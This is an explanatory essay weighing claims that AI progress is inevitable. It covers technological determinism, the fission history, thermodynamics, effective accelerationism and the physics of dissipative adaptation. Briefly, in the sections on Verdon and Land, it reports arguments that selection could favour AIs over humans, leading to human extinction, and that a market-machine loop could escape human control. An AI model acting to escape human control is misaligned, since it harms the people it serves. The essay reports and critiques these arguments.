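# Is technological progress inevitable? Thermodynamic and accelerationist arguments, and the case that choice remains

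## What people mean when they call AI progress inevitable

Technological inevitability is the idea that inventions arrive, and societies adopt them, whatever any one person, firm or government decides. People have called steam power, the atom bomb and the internet inevitable, and in the 2020s they say it most often of artificial intelligence. Some advocates of faster AI development hold that physics, the logic of invention or competition makes advanced AI unavoidable, so trying to stop it is useless or even harmful. Critics answer that people still choose whether to build a technology, when to build it and what form it takes.

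Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a blunt version of the claim in October 2025. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and in much the same way, regardless of what anyone chooses now. It compares civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. Barnett and his coauthors expect autonomous agents to replace human workers entirely, and they think it is a mistake to hope that AI can be limited to tools that assist people.

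That is several claims at once, because "inevitable" can mean at least five things:

- Arrival: somebody will build the technology at some point.
- Timing: it will come at roughly a given date, and efforts to hurry or delay it will make little difference.
- Order: it will come after certain inventions and before others.
- Form: it will take one particular shape out of the several that are technically possible.
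- Use: once it exists, people will put it to particular purposes on a particular scale.

Barnett and his co-authors clearly claim that the arrival, order and form of new technology are inevitable. They are much less firm about timing than their title suggests. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and they end by inviting software engineers to help accelerate it. If hiring more engineers can bring automation sooner, its timing is not fixed. They also grant that regulating its use may be possible. Their claim is still a large one, but it leaves open much of what governments argue about.

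Timing probably matters most in practice, and it is the easiest of the five to blur. *On Inevitability* (borretti.me, 2026) points out that "inevitable", without a time frame, covers the entire future, and over a long enough future almost anything happens, including human extinction. That does not mean anyone should cause extinction this decade. The post proposes attaching a number of years, so that a person has to say whether superintelligence is "10-inevitable" or only inevitable in the long run. It argues that the ten-year claim is much harder to defend when frontier progress depends on very few companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

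Critics also blur these meanings. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, points to American school districts that banned phones after evidence emerged that smartphones and social media harm teenagers. The bans are a good example of people changing how they use a technology, but the smartphone had still arrived. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago. If that history is right, it counts against the idea that a technology's form is inevitable, though households got refrigerators either way.

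Other writers are more careful about which part of the inevitability claim they accept. *human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects "total technological determinism" and defends differential technological development, which is deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Someone can hold that view and still expect very capable AI to arrive.

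### Nuclear fission, taken apart

Fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, shows how much the five meanings can differ. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found it in uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch worked out what had happened. In August 1945, Hahn was in Allied captivity with Werner Heisenberg and other German scientists when they heard about Hiroshima. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) retells their conversation from Heisenberg's memoir. Hahn was so distraught that the others feared he might harm himself. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt because individual scientists are replaceable. If Hahn had missed fission, Heisenberg reasoned, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found it "a few years later".

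Heisenberg had good reason to find this comforting, and he reconstructed the talk from memory. But even if he was right that someone else would have discovered fission, a difference of "a few years" matters a great deal. If the discovery had come in 1942, it is hard to see how anyone could have had a bomb ready by August 1945. It might also have come sooner, since the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that a nucleus could break into large pieces, and physicists largely ignored her. Political conditions would have been very different if the discovery had come four years earlier or later.

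The order of discoveries was more constrained, because Hahn and Strassmann split uranium by bombarding it with neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only in 1932. The form the technology took was less constrained. The same reaction can drive a bomb or a power station, and countries that wanted power stations chose different designs. Canada built heavy-water reactors, while Britain built graphite reactors cooled by gas.

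As for use, Hahn argued that uranium should be used only for peaceful purposes and, by Heisenberg's account, had no influence on what the Americans did. Yet no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atom bombs, distinguished between building a weapon and using it when a security board questioned him in 1954 about the hydrogen bomb. "Let us not say about use," he told the board. Once he saw how to make the device, he said, it was clear that one had to at least make it, and the remaining problem was what to do with it afterwards. He came close to fatalism, the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does, about building the bomb but not about using it.

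### Technological determinism

These disputes belong to an older argument about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, or that it shapes society, or both, with little room for human choice. Someone could accept one of these claims without the other, for example by thinking that computers transform every society that adopts them but that a society could have declined to build them. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who remarked that the hand-mill brings a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill brings a society with industrial capitalists.

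In the 1950s, the French thinker Jacques Ellul made one of the starkest arguments that technology propels itself. In *The Technological Society*, he wrote about "technique", his broad term for organised methods of every kind, including propaganda and office administration as well as machines. He argued that the existing technical situation alone determines the next step, and that human intervention is only "an incidental cause" because anyone with up-to-date training could make the discovery. In his example, the kitchen garbage-disposal unit sends waste into the rivers, which then need a new method of purification. But Ellul claimed limitless progress only for techniques taken all together. He accepted that any single technique may run into barriers, and that nobody can know even a short time ahead where the next invention will appear. His theory therefore gives little support to a forecast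 about one technology by one date, which is what most claims about AI are.

The American economist Robert Heilbroner took a more cautious view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He asked whether technology evolves in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society. He thought the sequence was fixed, and that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, because technical advance follows one broad path, but he called his evidence suggestive, not proof. He accepted only "soft determinism", William James's phrase, about technology's effect on society. In his view, machines strongly influence how people organise work, but society also influences technology. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts, for instance, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but took hold in neither. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour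 was expensive.

Heilbroner's conclusion is the part of his argument most relevant to AI. He thought determinism was a problem specific to a historical period when markets and science had unleashed technical change but the agencies that might control it were still rudimentary. If he was right, technology seems unstoppable partly because institutions are weak, and a society could build stronger ones.

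Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, objected to technological determinism but did not reject it entirely. He reduced the strong version to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. He argued that neither can be proved, because nobody can isolate technology from climate, religion, markets and everything else that shapes a society. He also complained that scholars who made this point tended to drop the subject, even though railways and electrification had obviously remade modern life. Nine years later, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, he called determinism "much too strong" and proposed "technological somnambulism" instead. He wrote that people sleepwalk into new arrangements, as if signing contracts whose terms they can read only afterwards,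 and mostly don't notice the real choices they make along the way.

### Three grounds for the claim

People who drift into technological change without thinking about it could start to choose deliberately, so a defender of inevitability needs to explain why that would not change the outcome. Defenders cite competition, the structure of invention and physical law, which support different meanings of "inevitable".

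According to the race argument, competition makes restraint by one firm or country pointless or dangerous, because a rival will go ahead. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, wrote in 1947 that suppressing the new field would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about nations, predicting that any country that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. If the race argument works, it supports the claim that a technology will arrive, and arrive early. It may also support claims about the form the technology will take, since cheaper designs tend to drive out more expensive ones. But the argument depends on what rivals want and what they expect of one another. An enforceable agreement could defeat it, as could a shared belief that winning the race would be a disaster for the winner.

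The argument from the structure of invention starts from the tech tree, the network of dependencies in which each invention needs certain earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. These dependencies support claims about the order in which inventions arrive. They also support the claim that an invention will eventually arrive, if people keep searching and tend to find whatever has become possible. They are much weaker evidence of when it will arrive, and they cannot show that anyone will pay for the next step.

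Appeals to physical law come in two kinds that are easily confused. Barnett and colleagues speak of "hard physical constraints", meaning that nature limits what works and so narrows the options. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun online in 2022 that favours the fastest possible technological progress, claims that physics drives progress, because thermodynamics favours the growth of intelligence and energy use. A limit does not by itself drive anything, just as gravity limits how tall a tower can be without causing anyone to build one. Whether thermodynamics does drive progress is a question for physics.

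### Energy, entropy and the second law

Energy is the quantity whose total stays the same through every physical change. As a stone falls, its gravitational energy becomes energy of motion, which becomes heat when the stone hits the ground. Although the total never shrinks, people do use up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. The air in a room at a uniform 20 °C contains a great deal of thermal energy, but it can't run a heat engine in that room because a heat engine needs a temperature difference. For a system at a fixed temperature T and volume, free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the system's internal energy and S is its entropy. Dissipation is the conversion of useful energy into heat, as when a car's brakes warm up.

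Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees. In a tray of 100 coins, only one arrangement shows all heads, while about 10²⁹ show exactly fifty heads and fifty tails. If the tray is shaken, the coins drift towards an even split because nearly all arrangements lie close to one. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so the odds in favour of the most common kinds of arrangement are overwhelming. This is the basis of the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations.

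The word "isolated" matters because a system that is not isolated can lose entropy, as the contents of a refrigerator do. When something at absolute temperature T gains or loses heat Q, its entropy changes by Q/T. If the refrigerator draws 100 joules of heat from food at 275 kelvin, about 2 °C, the food's entropy falls by 100/275, or 0.36 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 40 joules of electricity, the refrigerator releases 140 joules of heat into a kitchen at 295 kelvin, and the kitchen's entropy rises by 140/295, or 0.47 joules per kelvin. Total entropy therefore rises by 0.11. If the same 100 joules moved into the kitchen without the motor, the kitchen would gain only 0.34, less than the food lost. Total entropy would have to fall, which is why an unplugged refrigerator does not cool anything.

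Earth is similar, but its energy comes from sunlight instead of a wall socket. The planet radiates away about as much energy as it absorbs, but the energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves as infrared. Astronomy (2017) explains that about 20 infrared photons go out for every visible photon that comes in. The same energy spread over 20 times as many photons has far more possible arrangements, and so far higher entropy. Forests and cities can therefore become more ordered while total entropy still rises.

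Opponents of evolution have long argued that life's growing complexity breaks the second law, and physicists have answered by estimating the entropy involved. Daniel Styer, whose figures appear in *Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (2010), calculated that about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy pass through the Earth every second, while evolution requires a decrease of at most around 300 joules per kelvin per second. The first figure is more than a trillion times the second. The physicist Emory Bunn, in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics* (2009), dropped one of Styer's assumptions, made a very generous allowance for the decrease life might require, and still found it orders of magnitude too small to cause a conflict. The second law therefore allows for both life and industry, with ample margin. But sunlight does not necessarily produce either one. The Moon, where nothing grows,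 also absorbs sunlight and sends it back as infrared.

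## The effective-accelerationist argument, step by step

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022, when an account called Beff Jezos announced it. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the response as a mixture of praise, criticism and bafflement. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. He chose the name as a retort to effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. On 10 July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) offered a "physics-first view" of the movement. Bayeslord is a co-founder who posts anonymously, as Verdon did until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

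The text is a list of bullet points, and its authors call it "quickly put together". In 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu and two colleagues, John Greer and Lei Huang, interviewed Verdon for an episode of Hsu's podcast, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Verdon told Greer that he wrote up his principles during his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI. Nobody should expect a proof from notes like these. But they contain an argument, and it has six steps:

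1. Matter driven by an outside energy source rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and futures where it has done so are exponentially more likely. (Cites physics.)
2. Evolution is a special case, because good replicators consume more free energy between them. (Extends the physics to biology.)
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets living things spot patterns that help them get resources. (Analogy.)
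4. Firms, states and other groups are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources under the same principle. (Analogy.)
5. Capitalism is a form of intelligence, because it steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation maintain itself and grow. (Analogy.)
6. People should help this process go faster. (Value judgement.)

### From driven matter to markets

Jezos and bayeslord take the claim about driven matter from the physicist Jeremy England, who called the process dissipative adaptation. Matter is "driven" when it receives energy that can do work. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the examples of shaking a Petri dish and striking a primordial soup with lightning, and contrasts them with a warm bath, which supplies only degraded thermal energy. England proposed a tendency that holds under stated conditions, but Jezos and bayeslord leave out the conditions and write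 that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

Natural selection favors traits that help organisms leave descendants. Every organism needs free energy to live, which makes the move to evolution look natural, but using less energy sometimes helps an organism leave more descendants. Mexican cavefish lost their eyes after their ancestors moved into dark caves, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy. Intelligence also takes a lot of energy, and bacteria have thrived without brains for more than three billion years.

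Jezos and bayeslord also claim that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, and that "zombie" intelligences, which are capable but unconscious, would lose out in competition. They give no evidence for either claim. They have no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. If machines replace people, the claim about zombies is the only assurance in the notes that conscious beings will remain.

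Firms and states resemble organisms in that they take in resources, compete and sometimes die. Mother Jones quotes Verdon calling charitable giving a waste because a charity, unlike a corporation, is not a self-sustaining organism. However, a firm has no genome, and two firms can merge overnight if their shareholders vote for it. Legislatures also decide much of what kills a firm. For example, bankruptcy law lets an insolvent airline keep flying while it renegotiates its debts, and voters could change that law.

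The idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence is more plausible than it may seem, because markets process information and change people's behaviour without anyone coordinating them. When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, for example, the price rises, some people drink less coffee and farmers elsewhere plant more. But markets respond to what people will pay for, which is often different from what helps civilisation grow. A factory that poisons a river can be very profitable if the people downstream have no way to charge it for the damage.

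A bigger problem with treating society as one adapting organism is that governments are part of the organism too. Jezos and bayeslord count "hierarchies of information propagation and control" as part of civilisation's intelligence, and regulators and legislatures are such hierarchies. If society is a thermodynamic process that adapts to its surroundings, then a law restricting AI is one of its adaptations, just as a new AI company is, and the physics gives no reason to side with the company. Jezos and bayeslord need a separate argument to show that governments should stay out of the way, and they offer one about the weaknesses of central control.

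Effective accelerationists also need a reason to think the outcome is good. They write of following the "will of the universe" and having "faith" in the process of adaptation, which is a value judgement that a person could reject while accepting all of the physics. People who share much of the evolutionary picture have drawn the opposite conclusion. In December 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that customers select the AIs they find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs. The reply is partly fair, but people domesticated wolves by controlling which animals bred, so the comparison supports keeping control of the selection process more than giving it up.

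In 2022, at least, Jezos and bayeslord treated the direction of progress as given by nature but its speed as something people could change. Although their notes read as fatalistic in places, they do not claim that AI will arrive on schedule whatever people do. They warn that over-regulation "slows down progress" and that holding civilisation static would be a recipe for catastrophe, which they would have no need to do if slowing down were impossible.

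### The case against central control

The argument against central control does not depend on thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord say that officials rely on crude models that include only a rule's most obvious effects. Society is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow until they make any forecast useless, or as Verdon put it to Fridman, "a bit of fuzz becomes a lot of fuzz". Officials also see only part of what is happening, and information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. In their view, even perfect surveillance would not help, because people could not fit what it revealed into a model they understood. A hierarchy is also fragile, because anyone who corrupts the people at the top controls everything below them.

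Much of this is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that prices bring together. That is a strong argument against having a ministry set the price of bread, but a much weaker one against simple prohibitions. Governments that took lead out of petrol needed to know that lead damages children's brains and that cars could run without it, but they did not need a model of the whole economy.

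Chaos also makes progress hard to forecast. Verdon refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone because he thinks the system is too chaotic, yet in the same answer he says the laws of physics show that it "will want to grow". Both claims can be true. Nobody can forecast the weather in Toronto for a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January, because the Earth's tilt changes how much sunlight the city gets. To predict growth in the same way, someone would have to identify a similarly reliable cause and show that it outweighs wars, laws and changes of mind.

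Verdon told Fridman that instead of regulation he would rely on liability and on customers, who will not want to buy unreliable AI. He expected outside auditing firms to emerge because buyers would want proof of reliability. Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation and bad faith, and Verdon answered that this was why people needed free speech and free information. Liability is an awkward alternative for him, however, because courts and legislatures have to define and enforce it.

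On Hsu's podcast in 2026, he said that he used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks a balance is important. He argued that the top of a hierarchy should send few instructions down because so little information reaches it. His model was the US Federal Reserve, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He thought some regulation of AI might be acceptable on these terms, though he preferred none until people understand the technology better.

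This principle is sensible, but it does not exclude the policies Verdon dislikes most. A ban on training models above a certain size contains very little information, so it is closer to an interest rate than to a five-year plan. He would have to oppose it on other grounds, such as his usual objections that it would concentrate power and reduce variance.

### Fisher's theorem

The mathematical part of the case against control concerns variance, or how widely things differ from one another. Jezos and bayeslord cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their wording, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society that suppresses variance will lose its ability to adapt.

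The simplest version of the theorem takes only a few lines. Suppose a population contains several types that breed true. Type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population, and each member leaves *wᵢ* offspring, so average fitness is *w̄* = Σ*pᵢwᵢ*. In the next generation the type's share is *pᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*, because types that leave more offspring take up more of the population. The new average is Σ*pᵢwᵢ*²/*w̄*, and subtracting the old one gives:

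Change in average fitness = Var(*w*)/*w̄*

If half the microbes in a colony leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The next generation is one quarter slow type and three quarters fast type, so the average rises by ½ to 2.5, which matches the formula. If every microbe had left two descendants, the variance would have been zero and selection could not have changed the average.

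Fisher's statement was narrower than the version in the notes. He referred to genetic variance, the part of the differences in fitness that offspring reliably inherit, which excludes differences due to luck. As George Price showed in 1972, Fisher was describing only the change that selection produces directly, with the environment held constant. Actual average fitness can fall if, for example, a new disease arrives or rivals improve. Fisher thought the environment usually got worse in such ways.

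The same equation applies to markets if a firm's market share replaces a type's share of the population, and the factor by which the firm's sales grow replaces offspring. The economist Stanley Metcalfe developed this in the 1990s under the name "Fisher's principle". But the equation shows only that the average growth rate rises because fast-growing firms come to make up more of the total. This holds for cigarette makers as well as vaccine makers, because "fitness" here means growth, and the theorem has no term for whether that growth benefits anyone.

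The theorem also doesn't support leaving markets alone. Selection reduces variance. Among the microbes, variance drops from 1 to 0.75 in a single generation and keeps falling towards zero as the fast type takes over. The market equivalent is one firm driving out the rest. Something has to keep supplying new variety, and the theorem does not specify what. It could be entrepreneurs, but it could also be public research grants, or competition authorities that stop a dominant firm from buying every promising rival. Verdon himself worries about one company or country gaining an AI far ahead of everyone else's, and unrestrained competition is one way that could happen.

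Hsu put a better objection to Verdon, on behalf of people who fear AI. He suggested that they would welcome as much variance as possible if they could keep the risk of disaster for humans low. Verdon answered that this trade is impossible, because cutting the extremes also removes the "black swan" events that produce great innovations. But people often cut one tail of a distribution without cutting the other. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses but not their gains, which encourages them to fund riskier companies. Drug trials stop many dangerous medicines, and although they do real harm by delaying good ones, they are far from ending medical innovation. Whether anyone can do something similar for AI is a practical question. Fisher's theorem doesn't help answer it, and doesn't apply to a population that has gone extinct.

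### Nick Land and Marc Andreessen

Jezos and bayeslord aim to hasten the "technocapital singularity", a phrase that appears in the opening of "Meltdown", a 1994 essay by Nick Land, a British philosopher then teaching at the University of Warwick. Land described markets and machines as a loop in which commerce pays for technology and technology expands commerce, until the loop escapes human control. In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon told Greer in 2026, "I'm Landian", meaning that he believes capitalism is "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm".

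Land wrote, with more relish than regret, that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Verdon keeps Land's runaway loop but expects it to bring longer lives, cheap intelligence and settlements on other planets. He also bases it on thermodynamics, whereas Land based it on economics. Economic loops can stall, as many economies have when a war came or a resource ran out. A loop driven by a law of thermodynamics would be much harder to interrupt, if such a law applied.

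The most widely read version of these ideas dropped nearly all of the physics. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He took the "techno-capital machine" from Land and, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* notes, named Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". But he reversed Land's conclusion and insisted that the machine benefits people. His main argument was economic. He called innovation in a market system "inherently philanthropic", as Mother Jones quotes, and relied on economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That figure is an average across many innovations, so it doesn't show whether a particular one will do more harm than good.

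Andreessen defined accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wrote that slowing AI at all would lead to deaths, and he compared preventing a life-saving AI to murder. The comparison only makes sense if people can slow AI down. Andreessen was urging people to choose acceleration, and he spent much of the manifesto attacking those who might choose otherwise.

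### How Verdon has restated the view

Since 2022, Verdon has described the future as something physics makes more likely, as something people bring about by believing in it, and as something nobody can stop. He often uses more than one of these descriptions in the same conversation.

Speaking to Fridman in 2023, Verdon mostly talked about likelihood. He said that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are exponentially more likely, and so "the universe is biased towards certain futures". A bias is much weaker than a guarantee, because less likely outcomes can still happen, and Verdon has never quantified the bias he describes.

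He then added that the future would be better "statistically, and we can make it so". This draws on hyperstition, a word from Land's circle at Warwick for an idea that helps make itself true. Verdon thinks optimists build companies and so produce the future they expect, while people who obsess over AI disaster make it more likely. He told Hsu that researchers who dwell on terrible viruses may end up creating one and letting it leak. He also credits pessimists with the AI boom, saying their vivid picture of human-level AI persuaded the heads of AI labs that it would be an extremely valuable product.

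Beliefs can fulfil themselves, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it. They can also defeat themselves, as when programmers who feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 spent years repairing them, and the date passed with only minor trouble. If a future arrives because enough people expect it, they could prevent it by expecting something else. Verdon acts as though he accepts this. He told Greer that he created his online character to shift opinion, and through it policy, and that without such a counterweight the outcomes would have been "pretty bad".

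In February 2024, Verdon said that e/acc aims to maximise free energy and denied that its goal was entropy. He was speaking in a three-hour debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Critics often, and understandably, take the goal to be entropy, since the 2022 notes describe life as converting free energy into entropy, and in 2023 Verdon told Fridman that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that life does this well. Leahy asked whether the aim of maximising free energy meant that e/acc should want to trigger the collapse of the false vacuum, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in its path.

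It was a debater's question, but Verdon's distinction is real. A forest fire and a wood-burning power station both turn the energy in timber into heat, and the power station also lights a town. Someone can value the light without valuing the heat, but the physics behind the 2022 notes concerns the heat. The theorem that Jezos and bayeslord cite relates the odds of a process running forwards instead of backwards to the entropy it produces. It therefore becomes less relevant to what Verdon wants the less he cares about entropy for its own sake.

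His goal has kept changing since then. In the 2026 interview he spoke of maximising the capture of free energy, the persistence of civilisation and the amount of intelligence in the universe, and he called the last of these "the ultimate good". These goals can conflict, since a small, frugal society might outlast one that burned through its resources to build more computers. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary by a critic, complains that Verdon alternates between modest claims and much stronger ones. It also notes that he briefly admitted to valuing more than growth and free energy.

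Verdon made the strongest claim in the same interview, where he called progress a "fundamental law of nature", tied it to the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that "it's inevitable". Later he said that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress". But he also said that progress is a tendency with "fluctuations", that the world is "way more steerable than you think", and that panic and shutdowns would lead to a bad future. He described two versions of Earth. One keeps accelerating and learns to deflect asteroids. The other falls under a world government that stifles technology, and an asteroid eventually wipes that Earth out.

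Both Earths obey the laws of physics, so on Verdon's own account physics does not determine which one comes about. He can still argue that societies that stop advancing tend not to last, which is what his slogan "accelerate or die" means. But this claim concerns which societies survive in the long run, and any one of them remains free to stop.

When Hsu pressed him on what stopping AI would take, Verdon said there would always be "a rebellious group somewhere", so a government would have to police the whole planet, down to "every ounce of compute" and every person building a computer in a basement. He thinks that would end in tyranny, and said he would rather die than let it happen. These are serious objections to a global ban, but they rest on politics and how rivals behave, not on thermodynamics.

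## What the physics of driven systems proves

The exponential in the 2022 notes comes from established physics. England's work on driven matter starts from an exact relation that physicists use routinely. He and his colleagues have based several claims on it, some much better supported than others, but none quite matches the claim in the notes.

### Crooks's relation

A film of two gas molecules colliding looks normal played backwards, but a film of a book falling off a table does not, even though the book's molecules obey the same reversible laws. The difference is that the book heats the floor when it lands. For the reverse to happen, huge numbers of jiggling molecules in the floor would all have to push upwards at the same moment.

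The simplest case to calculate is a molecule in a warm liquid, at absolute temperature T, that hops between two states, x and y. Once it has settled into equilibrium, the chance of finding it in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and it hops from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. If x has more energy, the molecule spends less time there, so it must be quicker to leave x than to leave y. Working this out gives

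P(y→x) / P(x→y) = exp(−Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the molecule gives to the liquid when it hops from x to y. Q/kT is also the entropy that the liquid gains, in units where k equals 1.

In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks showed that the same rule holds for a whole path through many states, even while an outside force drives the system:

P(path run backwards) / P(path run forwards) = exp(−entropy released to the surroundings)

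In the backward run, every molecule starts with its velocity reversed, and the outside force goes through its changes in reverse order. One unit of entropy corresponds to about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. A process that releases 10 units is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely to run forwards than backwards. A half-kilogram book releases around 10²¹ units when it falls off a table, which is why nobody has seen one jump back up.

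Crooks's relation gives an exact, exponential link between dissipation and probability, but it compares a path only with its own reverse. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, credits an anonymous referee with pointing out that a path can be likelier than its reverse without being likelier than a completely different path from the same starting point. For example, knowing that a fallen book will stay on the floor doesn't tell us whether a book now on the table will fall. Effective accelerationists need to compare different paths, because they want to know which of several futures will follow from the present.

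### Comparing two outcomes

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the relation from single paths to outcomes that people can observe, such as one bacterium becoming two. An outcome of this kind covers a vast number of microscopic arrangements, and many paths lead to it. Suppose a system starts in condition X and may end in condition A. Then

P(A→X) / P(X→A) = ⟨exp(−Δs)⟩

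where Δs is the total entropy that a path produces, inside the system as well as outside it, and the brackets mean an average over all the paths from X to A.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this to compare two possible outcomes, A and B. They wrote the equation once for each outcome, divided one by the other and took logarithms. The result is easiest to read in the form that Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) gave it in a preprint of the same title:

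ln [P(X→A) / P(X→B)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [P(A→X) / P(B→X)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B, and A is the likelier outcome if the right-hand side is positive.

Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. A larger Ω makes the outcome more likely, just as shaken coins drift towards an even split because more arrangements of heads and tails produce that split than any other.

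The next term concerns the chance that the system would return from the outcome to X in the same length of time. An outcome becomes more likely when it is easier to undo, because most changes have to pass through a high-energy arrangement, and lowering this barrier speeds up change in both directions.

Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of kT. A system can release heat by falling to a lower energy, as any hot object does when it cools. A driven system can also absorb work from the outside force and release it as heat. England's proposal is mostly about this second source.

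Φ corrects for unreliable dissipation. Suppose every path to A releases exactly 10 units of heat, while half the paths to B release 20 units and the other half release none. Both averages are 10. But for B the average of exp(−heat) is almost one half, and its logarithm is about −0.7, so B's dissipation counts for only 0.7 units and Φ cancels the other 9.3. Perunov and colleagues show that Φ cancels Ψ completely once a driven system has settled into a steady state. The heat a system releases by cycling through the same states, however much there is, doesn't make one outcome more likely than another.

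The notation changed between the preprint and the version published in Physical Review X. The preprint assumed that all the arrangements within an outcome are about equally likely. In the published version, the first term measures how far each outcome is, internally, from thermal equilibrium and counts against the one further away. The number of arrangements now enters through the free energy, and Ψ and Φ describe "dissipated work", the work the outside force does on the system minus any rise in the system's equilibrium free energy.

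### Why the outcome that dissipates more can lose

If outcome A dissipates 10 units more than B, its reversal term is 15 units lower, and the other terms are equal, then the natural logarithm of the odds of A over B is 10 − 15 = −5. The system is therefore about 148 times (e⁵) more likely to end up in B, even though A dissipates more.

A ball jiggling at random in a hollow between two valleys shows why. The floor of valley A is 10 units lower than the floor of valley B, but the pass leading into A is 5 units higher. A ball that reaches A releases 10 more units of heat than one that reaches B, and would have to climb 15 units more to get back. Which valley it reaches first depends on the passes, not the floors, and the odds are 148 to 1 in favour of B. If someone dug valley A another 10 units deeper, a ball going there would release 20 more units than one going to B, and the reversal term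 would be 25 lower, but the odds would stay the same.

If the ball had enough time to escape from both valleys repeatedly, it would reach equilibrium and spend about 22,000 times as long in A as in B. But that can take an extremely long time. A diamond at ordinary pressure would release energy by turning into graphite, for example, but the change is too slow for anyone to notice.

So we can't tell which of two futures is likelier from how much each dissipates unless we also know how hard each would be to reverse. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that to work out the reversal probabilities, a physicist would need the rate of every possible transition in the system, and could then skip the thermodynamics and simulate the whole thing. Extremely unlikely paths can also dominate an average of exponentials, so the researchers count only the paths that an observer might plausibly see. Someone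 who watched the same seed in the same pot for several weeks, a million times over, would never see a full-grown plant assemble itself in the last ten seconds. Counting only plausible paths makes the dissipation measurable in principle, but the reversal probability remains, and it is now the probability that the plant retraces its growth step by step back into a seed.

They describe their equation as essentially a summary of the constraints that come from time reversibility and the conservation of energy and probability. It is close to an accounting identity. Every company's books balance, whether it succeeds or fails, so you can't use that fact to predict next year's profit.

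### Models in which dissipation picks the winner

Perunov and his coauthors had to hold the reversal term fixed to get a prediction from the equation. Their simplest model has a particle in the middle of three wells in a row, with a barrier of height ΔE on each side. Without driving, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. They then make the left-hand well and barrier rise and fall together rapidly.

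The particle usually hops left when the left barrier is lowest, which is also when the well beyond it is lowest. It drops into the lowered well and releases ΔE/2 of heat, whereas a hop to the right releases none. If ΔE is 8 units, the particle hops left about 55 times as fast as it hops right when the barrier is lowest, and about 11 times as fast on average over the cycle. Hopping back is equally hard from either side, because the left well and its barrier move together. In this case the likelier outcome is the one that dissipates more, and the equation gives the correct factor at the barrier's lowest point, e⁴.

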